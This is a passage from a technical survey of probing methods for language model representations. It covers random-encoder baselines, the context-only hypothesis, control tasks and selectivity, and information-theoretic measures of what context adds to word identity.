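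Training matters much more when labelled data are scarce. With 1% of the labelled sentences, the untrained encoders fall seven points below the baseline on parts of speech, while the language model loses two points of accuracy.

### How random weights can beat a lookup table

A simplified recurrent network shows how a vector picks up its neighbours without any training. Let x_t be the static embedding of word t and h_t the network's vector for that word. The network computes

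h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t

where A and B are matrices of random numbers. Substituting the same formula for h_{t−1}, and then for h_{t−2}, gives

h_t = B x_t + A B x_{t−1} + A² B x_{t−2} + …

The vector is therefore a sum with one term for the word itself and one for each word before it. When the vectors have hundreds of dimensions, these terms point in largely unrelated directions, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. If A shrinks the vectors it multiplies, more distant words contribute less to the sum. An LSTM adds gates that control how much of the old vector it keeps, and an encoder that works in both directions has a second sum for the words that follow.

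"Run" therefore has one vector after "the" and another after "to". The lookup table must give both the same tag, but a probe can learn from labelled examples that the first is a noun and the second a verb. Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probe memorises such configurations of words along with their tags. It might also learn looser rules, for example that "to" makes a verb more likely whatever the next word is. In both cases, the probe learns the grammar from its labelled examples, and the network only records which words are nearby. Engineers have long used random networks this way in reservoir computing, where they freeze a random recurrent network and train only a classifier on its output.

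Memorisation also explains the collapse with little data, since a few hundred sentences contain few repeated combinations of words. With 1% of the data, neighbouring words even lower the probe's part-of-speech accuracy, from about 79% on the untrained encoders' static embeddings to 74.5% on their first layer. A random layer changes the vector of "run" whenever its neighbours change, which probably makes the word harder to recognise from a few examples.

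### What the static embeddings contribute

A probe on layer 0, the static embeddings, must give a word the same tag every time, so with enough data it should score about the same as the lookup table. It does when given all the labelled sentences. On parts of speech, the lookup table scores 89.9%, layer 0 of the untrained encoders scores 90.1% and 90.2%, and layer 0 of the trained networks scores between 89.6% and 90.6%.

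Some of these scores are above the baseline, which Zhang and Bowman describe as an upper bound for layer 0. The true limit is the ceiling for word identity, which a table built from training data does not reach. Trained embeddings can close part of that gap because they place similar words close together. Random embeddings have no such structure, so their lead of two or three tenths of a point probably comes from details such as how the table breaks ties and which tag it gives to words without an entry.

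With 1% of the data, the gap is much larger. On parts of speech, the baseline reaches 81.8% and layer 0 of the language model reaches 89.7%. The next table splits the language model's margin over the baseline into the points layer 0 gains and the points the contextual layers add.

| Task | Probe's training data | Margin over the baseline | Gained by layer 0 | Added by contextual layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
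| Part of speech | 1% | 13.0 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| | 100% | 7.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 21.6 | 5.2 | 16.4 |
| | 100% | 21.5 | 0.4 | 21.1 |

On parts of speech, the margin nearly doubles when the probe has less training data, but the part that requires context shrinks. The rest comes from similarities between word types, which the lookup table ignores. On supertags, the margin hardly changes, but the part explained by layer 0 grows from 0.4 to 5.2 points. A probe on layer 0 is therefore a better baseline than the lookup table when the training set is small.

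### Predicting the neighbouring words

To test the memorisation hypothesis directly, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to predict a nearby word from a single vector. In "I love NLP", for example, a probe for the word two places back takes the vector of "NLP" and should predict "I". The possible answers were the roughly 1,000 words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus.

The untrained encoders recovered neighbouring words better than every trained network. Zhang and Bowman conclude that untrained LSTMs preserve their input better than trained ones, and that trained encoders must capture syntax beyond the identity of the neighbouring words. If tagging depended only on recovering those words, the untrained encoders should tag best, but the language models and translation models tag better.

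The frequency limit excludes very common words such as "the", "to" and "of", which are the neighbours that best distinguish a noun from a verb. Trained encoders might preserve these words well and lose the mid-frequency ones that the experiment measures. The result therefore shows that trained vectors contain less about mid-frequency neighbours, but not that they contain less about the neighbours that matter for tagging.

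In both trained and untrained encoders, the same probes predict adjacent words better from the first layer and tend to predict more distant words better from the second. Part-of-speech tagging with untrained encoders is also more accurate from the first layer (93.7%) than from the second (90.5%). A finding that parts of speech are easiest to read from lower layers may therefore reflect how stacked LSTMs combine words, regardless of what they learned.

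### The context-only hypothesis

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) turned this concern into a general objection to probing in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*. They argue that a word's vector may hold a compressed copy of the surrounding words, from which a probe can learn the task as an ordinary tagger or parser would. This challenges researchers' frequent assumption that a probe with access to only one word's vector cannot analyse a sentence, so its success must be due to structure already present in the vector. Their context-only hypothesis is that the probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. They argue that a study should have to reject this hypothesis before it claims to have found linguistic structure.

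They repeated the neighbour experiment on BERT and ELMo to check that the hypothesis is plausible for trained models. The text came from the English Web Treebank, with 43,124 training examples and 8,282 possible words. They trained a separate probe, with one hidden layer of 64 units, for each position from three words before the target to three words after it.

The probes identify 6% to 12% of neighbouring words from BERT's layer 0. This is a single-token baseline, since some words are easy to guess from the one beside them. For example, "the" often follows "of". Accuracy rises to 62.3% for the next word in layer 3 and 51.2% for the previous word in layer 2. It peaks at 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. The probe recovers the target word itself only about 85% of the time even from layer 0, which sets a practical ceiling. For ELMo, the best accuracy on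 either adjacent word is about 44%.

Kunz and Kuhlmann regard these figures as conservative because a probe that answers "walks" when the neighbour is "walked" counts as wrong, although for many tasks "walks" would be almost as useful. They also offer an alternative account of the finding that BERT handles parts of speech in lower layers and sentence structure in the middle ones. Adjacent words are easiest to recover in layers 2 and 3, and words two or three places away in layers 5 and 6. A tagging probe would then do best in the layers where adjacent words are easiest to recover, and a parsing probe in those where the wider context is.

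They then ask which of the usual comparisons could reject the hypothesis. Random word vectors and static embeddings give the probe no information about the neighbours. With random labels, the probe still receives that information, but it doesn't help because each label depends only on the word type. A probe could therefore beat any of these baselines by using neighbours alone. An untrained encoder is a stronger comparison because its output includes information about the neighbours. But a trained encoder may compress the context into a more convenient form, or preserve different parts of it, and a probe could benefit from either without finding any syntax.

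### Can small training sets settle the matter?

Zhang and Bowman's results with 1% of the training data are the best available evidence that a probe on the language model does not depend on memorised configurations. A probe that did should do badly with so few examples, and probes on the untrained encoders do, but the probe on the language model does not. Kunz and Kuhlmann object that nobody has shown how small a training set must be to stop a probe from learning the task itself.

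They also report that probes trained on few examples did better with BERT's static embeddings (layer 0) than with a contextual layer (layer 6). The probes received pairs of words and predicted either the grammatical relation between them or whether one depends on the other. Layer 0 beat layer 6 with up to 1,024 training examples on the first task and up to 512 on the second, and layer 6 did better with more data. If the contextual layers encode these relations directly, their advantage should be largest when training examples are few. An informal look at the errors suggested that probes on static embeddings learn easy relations faster, such as the one between a noun and its determiner, perhaps because "the" always has the same vector in layer 0.

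Vector size also matters. ELMo's static embeddings have half as many dimensions as its contextual layers. At every training size, the probe was less accurate on the original embeddings than on the first contextual layer. When the researchers joined each embedding to a copy of itself, which added no information, the probe was more accurate on the doubled embeddings than on the contextual layer with up to 2,048 training examples. With all the data, its accuracy was 72.9% with the copy and 72.7% without it, compared with 85.7% on the contextual layer.

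These results are consistent with Zhang and Bowman's. One per cent of their training sentences contains nearly 10,000 labelled words. That is more than twice the largest training set in the BERT experiment and about ten times the size at which layer 6 overtook layer 0. At that size, the language model's contextual layers are five points ahead of its layer 0 on parts of speech and 16 points ahead on supertags. However, Kunz and Kuhlmann show that a comparison at a single small size is unreliable, and they recommend plotting accuracy over a range of sizes.

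The 1% result rules out the hypothesis that the language model stores a word's neighbours as arbitrary symbols, as an untrained encoder does, and that the probe memorises combinations of them. It does not rule out a milder version, in which the vector of "run" records that the previous word resembles "the", "a" and "my", but not exactly which word it is. A probe could then learn from very few examples that "run" is a noun after such words, using only a summary of one neighbour. Whether that counts as syntax is partly a matter of definition, since the summary amounts to the neighbour's part of speech.

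In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) provide evidence that trained vectors contain summaries of this kind. They probed BERT, ELMo and GPT with five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", constructed so that a static embedding of any word except the one being asked about gave no clue to the answer. From the vector of one word, they could often recover with near-perfect accuracy whether another was singular or plural, or animate or inanimate. Accuracy was much lower for identifying which of 30 nouns was the subject, far above chance but far below 100%. This fits Zhang and Bowman's finding that trained encoders are worse than untrained ones at identifying neighbours but better at tagging.

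Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, trained part-of-speech probes on BERT models for seven languages and measured accuracy separately for words with their most frequent tag and words with a different one. The single-token baseline gets every word in the second group wrong, so a probe needs context to do well there. Accuracy on this group peaked at layer 6 on average, but the largest gain from one layer to the next came in layer 1 or 2 in every model. These large early gains come in about the same layers where adjacent words are easiest to recover from BERT, as the context-only hypothesis would predict. The result is equally compatible with early layers computing a word's part of speech from the words beside it.

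### Untrained transformers

The experiments with untrained encoders above used LSTMs, whereas current language models are transformers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a left-to-right transformer with random weights also preserves its whole input. For any two different texts, the distance between their last tokens' vectors is a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only on a vanishingly small set of weights. Some setting of the weights always gives the two texts different vectors, so random weights do so with probability one. They also proved that ordinary training preserves this property. However, two vectors can differ by too little for a small probe to learn the difference from limited data, so the theorem doesn't show how much an untrained transformer would help a tagging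 probe.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) measures this for BERT, as part of a broader argument that interpretability research should test its findings on randomised networks. The experiment compares part-of-speech probes on each layer of trained BERT with probes on 100 copies that have random weights, using 500 sentences. For each layer, the test computes

p = (1 + k) / (100 + 1)

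where k is the number of random copies on which the probe does at least as well as on the trained model. The smallest possible value is about 0.01. Only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of it is available from each token's own embedding, and that embedding remains readable after it passes through random layers.

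Comparing a trained network with a fully random one measures the combined effect of trained embeddings and trained layers. The same paper also uses a version that keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers above them. There, the probes predict a different property, the map coordinates of places, from the places' names in the small language model Pythia-160m. Static embeddings explain about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the figure falls to about 38% by the last random layer. The trained model's final layers do significantly better than the random ones. The same design could measure what trained layers add to trained embeddings for parts of speech.

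Probes also recover exact words better at some tokens in a sentence than at others. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and nearby tokens. Accuracy for the current and preceding tokens drops sharply in the early layers at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", or of a word that the tokenizer splits, but not at other tokens. A probe that uses the middle-layer vector of one of these last tokens has less access to the exact words, so the context-only hypothesis explains its accuracy less well there than at other positions.

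## Random labels for each word: control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses the trained model rather than an untrained encoder, but gives every word type a random label. The model cannot have learned these labels in training, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on this control task. Durrani and colleagues later reported selectivity for BERT.

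### Building a control task

For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang drew one of the 45 Penn Treebank tags at random for each word type and left the probe's input unchanged. Tags that are common in the corpus were more likely to be drawn, so the random labels are distributed much like the real ones. If "dog" is assigned "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test data is labeled an adverb, and "run" has the same tag after "the" as after "to".

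They also built a control for dependency edges, where the task is to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. In "The dog barked", the parent of "the" is "dog" and the parent of "dog" is "barked". The answer is a position in the sentence, so giving each word type a fixed random position would not work, because sentences differ in length. Instead, they randomly assign each word type one of three rules with equal probability: its parent is always the word itself, always the first word of the sentence, or always the last. This control requires slightly more than memorising, because the probe must also recognise which vector belongs to the first or last word.

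Control tasks can also be built for inputs other than single words. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use selectivity to track what small language models learn during training. For properties of word pairs and triples, they give each distinct pair or triple its own random value. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences.

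### The ceiling of a control task

Let u be the share of test tokens whose word type is missing from the training data, and m the share of those tokens that a constant guess gets right. A perfect memoriser is right on every known word, since a known word never changes its random label, and on a fraction m of the others. The ceiling is therefore

(1 − u) + u · m = 1 − u(1 − m)

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 test tokens are unseen, so u = 0.1. If the most common random tag covers 13% of those tokens, then m = 0.13 and the ceiling is 1 − 0.1 × 0.87 = 91.3%. For dependency edges, the three rules are equally likely, so m is about one third and the ceiling is about 93.3%.

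Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the single-token baseline's lookup table reaches this ceiling without any trained weights. The table reaches only about 92% accuracy on real English tags, but on random tags it makes errors only on unseen words.

### How the control task differs from the baseline

The single-token baseline measures how well a word's identity predicts its real label, and its score is the same for every probe and model. A control task measures how well a particular probe can memorise a random label for each word from a particular set of vectors. The real labels affect the control task only through their overall frequencies. One measure can therefore be high when the other is low, as in these two hypothetical studies (accuracies in percent, selectivity in points).

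| Study | Single-token baseline | Probe on real labels | Probe on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly unambiguous words, small probe | 99 | 98 | 45 | 53 |
| Words that are nouns half the time and verbs half the time, large probe | 50 | 95 | 93 | 2 |

The small probe is highly selective, but the lookup table does slightly better, so the result is no evidence that the vectors encode context.

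The large probe can memorise almost anything, and its selectivity is close to zero. But no predictor that sees only the word could exceed 50% on these real labels, so a score of 95% requires information about the rest of the sentence, even with selectivity this low.

ELMo's static layer 0 shows the same difference in practice. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, reran the part-of-speech experiment with a large probe and measured test accuracy. On layer 0, the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, a selectivity of −2.6. The layer contains no context, so ambiguous words limit the probe's accuracy on real tags but not on random ones. On the first contextual layer, the probe scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones.

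Letter counting is an extreme case because a word's spelling fully determines how often it contains a given letter, so a lookup table is always right about words it has seen. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks do not apply to its letter-counting probes, partly because its training and test sets have no words in common. With such a split, u = 1 and the ceiling of the control task falls to m, because memorising the training words does not help with the test words. The lookup table fails for the same reason, even though the word determines the label.

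Both kinds of comparison are also possible for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate "recovering" from "failed" internal states, taken from different positions in a model's written reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which tests how well the probe can memorise labels by position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so the best a probe can do is predict that position's success rate, like a position-only baseline. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

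### Linear probes and probes with hidden layers

Hewitt and Liang ran their main experiments on ELMo's first contextual layer. Their simplest probe was linear for parts of speech and bilinear for dependency edges. A bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying one word's vector by a weight matrix and then by the other word's vector. The more flexible, non-linear probes had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

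Each cell below gives accuracy on the real task, accuracy on the control task, and selectivity. The last column shows settings that the researchers picked by hand for high selectivity and accuracy.

| Task and probe | Default | With dropout | Picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 67.3 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 93.4 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 |
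| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 94.1 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 73.7 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

On parts of speech, the linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer are almost equally accurate, at 97.2% and 97.3%, but they score 71.2% and 92.8% on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the extra tenth of a point may come from the larger probe's flexibility, so it may not be evidence of anything more in ELMo. Even the linear probe memorises a great deal. A small number of common words make up much of any text, so a probe can score well on random tags without learning those of rare words.

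Dropout, which sets a random share of a probe's inputs or hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It made the part-of-speech probes with hidden layers slightly less selective. This is probably because dropout discourages a probe from fitting patterns that occur only in its training data, whereas a word's random label is the same in the test data. A method that helps a probe generalise can therefore also help it memorise words.

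Shrinking the probe worked better. For parts of speech, the researchers limited the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, which forces it to compress each vector to ten numbers before scoring the tags. They also cut the hidden layers to ten units. Accuracy on the real tags fell by at most 0.2 points, while selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 for the probe with one hidden layer. At this size, that probe has the same number of weights as the linear one, about 10,700 without bias terms, but it still gets 80.6% of the random tags right compared with 64.0%. Non-linearity therefore seems to help memorisation even when the number of weights is equal. (One sentence in the paper gives 45 as the limit for the probes with hidden layers, but the table's caption and the rest of the discussion give ten.)

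Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also produced accurate and selective probes, especially for dependency edges, but only at the right strength. Training on fewer sentences worked for parts of speech but reduced accuracy too much on dependency edges. Stopping training early had little effect on the part-of-speech probes.

The paper's text misreports the selectivity of the default bilinear dependency probe as 16.7. The table gives 6.6 for that probe and 16.7 for the one with dropout. The correct figure is 6.6, since it equals 89.0 − 82.4 and a later experiment with the same settings gives 6.7. The bilinear probe is therefore 7.3 points more selective than the probe with one hidden layer, not 17.4, and its accuracy is 3.3 points lower. The table also contradicts the paper's claim that the hand-picked settings were always more selective than dropout, since dropout gave the bilinear probe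 more than twice the selectivity of the hand-picked setting.

### Comparing the layers of ELMo

Earlier studies found that probes label parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers to an untrained LSTM that reads ELMo's trained static embeddings. In this table, the linear probe's control accuracy is its accuracy minus its selectivity.

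| Vectors | Linear: accuracy | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity, a strong clue to part of speech, is easier to recover from layers near the input. If so, the second layer could represent parts of speech just as well.

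They make a similar argument about the untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer scores 97.1% on the untrained vectors and 97.0% on the second layer. Despite the similar scores, they conclude that the second-layer probe must rely on properties that emerged in training, because word identity is harder to read from that layer. "Must" is too strong, since that probe still gets about 88% of the random tags right. A blog post about the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, is more cautious about the comparison between ELMo's two layers, saying that the result reopens the question without settling it.

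Later work supports the explanation for parts of speech. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) gave the probe each word's static embedding along with its contextual vector, so that a layer gained nothing from making the word easier to identify. The first layer still did better than the second, but the gap shrank by at least half. Small differences in accuracy can also be noise. Voita and Titov found that, with a larger probe, the random seed changed which layer was more accurate.

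Hewitt and Liang report that every probe is more selective on the second layer for both tasks, but on dependency edges their bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

This use of selectivity assumes that control accuracy depends on the vectors, not only on the probe's capacity. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, confirmed this for GPT-2. A linear probe's accuracy on random tags fell from 48.8% to 35.8% when they replaced all of GPT-2's trained weights with random ones. For a probe with hidden layers, it fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. A low control score can therefore mean that the probe is weak or that word identity is hard to read from the vectors. Comparing several probes on one set of vectors, or one probe on several sets, helps to separate these explanations.

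### Should a probe be bad at memorising?

Pimentel and colleagues reject selectivity as a way to choose probes. They treat probing as a way to estimate how much information the vectors carry about the labels. A probe can miss some of that information but cannot add to it, so the most accurate probe, however large, gives the best estimate. They conclude that there is no real difference between a probe learning the task and the vectors encoding it.

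They also question whether memorisation should count against a probe. Knowing a language involves memorising a great deal, including its words, and choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that memorise poorly. The control task also lacks the ambiguity of real language, because it makes "love" always a noun or always a verb.

Hewitt and Liang found that probes with a hidden layer were better than linear probes at telling adjectives from nouns, but often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. They suspect that the hidden layer combines separate signs of a plural and a name into a distinction that ELMo itself does not encode. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the probe with a hidden layer makes fewer errors overall, so the linear probe is more likely to mislead researchers about what the vectors contain.

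Hewitt and Liang can reply that it matters whether the model or the probe did the memorising, and that penalising memorisation by the probe does not penalise memorisation by the model. A model that has learned that "dog" is a noun can give it features in common with other nouns, and a small probe can find those features from a few examples. If a probe has to store the tag of "dog" as a separate fact, the knowledge came from the annotated corpus.

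This reply justifies caution about large probes, but selectivity alone cannot show which kind of memorisation took place. It measures how much a probe can memorise when there is no other way to fit the labels. A probe that can memorise thousands of random tags may not need to memorise the real ones if the vectors already group words by class.

The blog post also replies to the argument about information, noting that nobody credits a camera with learning to classify images just because a neural network can learn to do so from its photographs. Similarly, Hewitt and colleagues observe that an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, but only the readable version is useful to a reader. On this view, probing should measure how accessible a model makes a property, which a probe of unlimited capacity would hide.

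Pimentel and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that a language model's vectors contain no more information about syntax than the sentence itself, so a perfect probe would teach researchers about the language and nothing about the model. They acknowledge that a model may make information easier to extract, and call for a rigorous definition of ease. Voita and Titov offer one that measures ease by both a probe's errors and its complexity. Their method prunes unnecessary units from the probe during training. On ELMo's first contextual layer, a probe that started with 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones. The real tags were therefore much easier to extract, and the accuracies of 97.7% for the real tags and 92.2% for the random ones understate the difference.

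Simplicity can't be the only criterion either. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) shows that for the simplest probes, word identity alone is the best input for tagging, ahead of BERT's vectors. Considering only accuracy, however, turns probing into ordinary tagging research. The paper recommends reporting accuracy over a range of probe complexities and including harder tasks such as full parsing.

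Hewitt and Liang found that probes with nearly equal accuracy can differ by more than 20 points in how well they memorise, so high accuracy alone does not show that a model has organised its vectors by part of speech. Their experiments do not show that the larger probe got its accuracy by memorising. The case for powerful probes is strongest when a simple probe fails, because the property may still be in the vectors in a form that the simple probe cannot read. The case is weaker when the aim is to explain what a model has learned.

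Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, try to reconcile the two sides. They show that a probe's error can fall either because the vectors contain more information or because the probe fits the task better, which supports Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They also argue that selectivity and the alternative measure from Pimentel and colleagues are nearly equivalent. But across more than 10,000 probe settings, a probe's rank on one measure only weakly predicted its rank on the other, with rank correlations of 0.16 for English, 0.14 for Spanish and 0.09 for French.

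### Accuracy on seen and unseen words

A more direct test for memorisation compares a probe's accuracy on words that were in its training data with its accuracy on words that were not, since memorised labels can help only with words the probe has seen. Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, made this comparison for probes that predict parts of speech and features such as gender and case from multilingual BERT. Some of their Hebrew and Turkish probes were more accurate on unseen words, so memorised labels cannot explain most of these probes' success.

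Selectivity was harder to compare across languages because it depended on the amount of training data. More examples give a probe more chances to memorise the random labels, which lowers selectivity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest values were 0.34 for Afrikaans and 0.38 for Spanish, which each had more than 20,000 training tokens. For the five languages with fewer tokens, the highest values were between 0.46 and 0.69.

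Seen and unseen words are hard to compare because unseen words are usually rarer and may belong to different classes. For example, an unseen word is much more likely to be a noun than a determiner. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) addresses this by selecting comparable sets of seen and unseen test words, so that a difference in accuracy is more likely to reflect memorisation.

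## Measuring in bits what context adds to the word

Selectivity and the margin over a single-token baseline are both differences between two accuracies. These differences can mislead in two ways because accuracy depends only on whether a probe's top choice is right. First, probes with equal accuracy can differ in how much probability they give to the right label, which measuring in bits takes into account. Second, a representation can match the word baseline's accuracy by being right on different words, in which case it contains information that the word lacks even though the margin is zero. Measuring that information requires a probe that receives the word and the contextual vector together.

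### Bits instead of right and wrong answers

A probe gives every label a probability. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q over the test words, where q is the probability it gave to the correct label. The value of −log₂ q is 0 bits when q is 1, 1 bit when q is 1/2, and 2 bits when q is 1/4.

Suppose two probes choose between noun and verb, and each is right on 90 of 100 words. One always gives its choice a probability of 90%, for an average cross-entropy of 0.47 bits per word. The other always gives its choice 60%, for an average of 0.80 bits. A third probe with the same accuracy always gives its choice 99.9%. Each of its ten errors adds almost ten bits to the total, so its average is 1.00 bits, about the same as giving both labels 50% every time.

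Such ties also occur in real experiments. In Hewitt and colleagues' results for the encoder RoBERTa, probes on layers 2 and 11 both label 85.4% of grammatical relations correctly, but their cross-entropies are 0.676 and 0.705 bits. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) compared several models on a set of sentence pairs and found that accuracy only loosely tracks information measured in bits.

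The entropy H(Y) of a label Y is the lowest cross-entropy that a predictor with no input can reach:

H(Y) = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y)

Take 1,000 tokens, of which 400 are "dog", always a noun, 400 are "eat", always a verb, and 200 are "run", half of them nouns and half verbs. Nouns and verbs are equally common, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Once the word type W is known, only "run" is uncertain. The remaining entropy, H(Y | W), is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits. The difference is the mutual information between word and label:

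I(Y; W) = H(Y) − H(Y | W) = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits

If the rest of the sentence always settles whether "run" is a noun, context adds the last 0.2 bits.

### The gain over the word type

Pimentel and colleagues used this arithmetic to compare a contextual vector R with the word it belongs to. Their control function c removes the context from R in two steps. It maps the vector back to its word type and then replaces the word type with a static embedding. The gain is the information about the label in R minus the information in c(R):

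G = I(Y; R) − I(Y; c(R)) = H(Y | c(R)) − H(Y | R)

c(R) is computed from R, so it cannot contain any information about the label that R lacks. The true gain is therefore never negative, and in the example it is 0.2 bits.

Nobody can calculate these entropies exactly, because the true probabilities are unknown. The researchers therefore trained one probe on contextual vectors and another on static embeddings, and subtracted the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's. An imperfect probe's cross-entropy is higher than the true entropy by some excess, so

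estimated gain = true gain + excess of the word probe − excess of the contextual probe

If the true gain is 0.2 bits and the excesses are 0.05 and 0.30, the estimate is −0.05. To keep both excesses small, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural networks of varying size for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

They applied the method to multilingual BERT in eleven languages, with training sets ranging from about 3,000 words for Marathi to 1.2 million for Czech. The two tasks were part-of-speech tagging and labeling the grammatical relation between a word and its parent in the sentence's tree. The relation probes received the vectors of both words, so their baseline uses two word identities instead of one.

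They used two kinds of static input. A one-hot code gives each word type its own entry and represents no similarity between words. FastText embeddings are trained on large amounts of text in the language and also use spelling. The table gives BERT's estimated gain over each, in bits.

| Language | Part of speech, over one-hot | Part of speech, over fastText | Relations, over one-hot | Relations, over fastText |
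|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| English | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 0.54 | −0.06 | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 0.26 | −0.03 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 0.82 | 0.27 | 1.10 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 0.99 | −0.11 | 1.27 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 0.52 | −0.13 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
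| Urdu | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The result for parts of speech depends on the baseline. Tamil has the highest gain over the one-hot code and one of the lowest over fastText. Neither baseline contains context, so the difference between them must come from what fastText provides about the words themselves, especially words missing from the probe's small training set. BERT has a positive gain over fastText in only five languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative probing task.

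They attribute the negative gains to the difficulty of fitting probes to finite data. Small training sets can't be the whole reason, because Marathi has the smallest set and a positive gain, while Finnish has over 160,000 training words and a negative one. Finnish, Turkish and Tamil words often show their grammatical role in their endings. FastText embeddings made for one language may capture those endings better than a BERT model that covers about a hundred languages.

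BERT has a positive gain on relations in every language. The largest is in English, and the paper describes it as 12% more information than the baseline. That percentage is 0.55 bits divided by 4.48, the entropy of the labels before the probe has any input. Like the ratio of baseline accuracy to probe accuracy, it includes everything the words already explain. FastText leaves 1.00 bits of uncertainty about English relations and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes 55% of the uncertainty that remains after fastText. For English parts of speech, the same calculation gives about 41% instead of 4.4%. The paper's percentages make these substantial contributions from context look minor.

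### What a perfect probe would measure

The control function can recover the word only if different inputs never produce the same vector. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this, and later work supports it for left-to-right transformers. Nikolaou and colleagues gave a proof, and in billions of comparisons across six language models they found no two texts with the same final vector. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from a layer's vectors. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no such collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models at full precision or after rounding the vectors to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers.

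In these models, the gain can reflect only the words before the target. BERT also uses the words after it, and Nikolaou and colleagues' proof does not cover models that do so.

This assumption lies behind Pimentel and colleagues' point that a perfect probe would teach researchers only about the language. If BERT's vectors preserve the whole sentence S, such a probe would find a gain of

H(Y | W) − H(Y | S)

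and nothing in this formula refers to BERT. Any difference between two models that preserve the sentence, trained or not, therefore comes from how well the probes can use their vectors.

Pimentel and Cotterell revised the framework a year later in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They observe that mutual information assumes the true probabilities are known, whereas a probe must learn them. They measure how many bits a representation saves a probe trained on N labelled examples, compared with predicting from label frequencies alone. The saving can be negative, and it approaches ordinary mutual information as N grows if the probe is flexible enough. Like description-length probing, which counts the bits needed to transmit a set of labels, this measure depends on the amount of training data.

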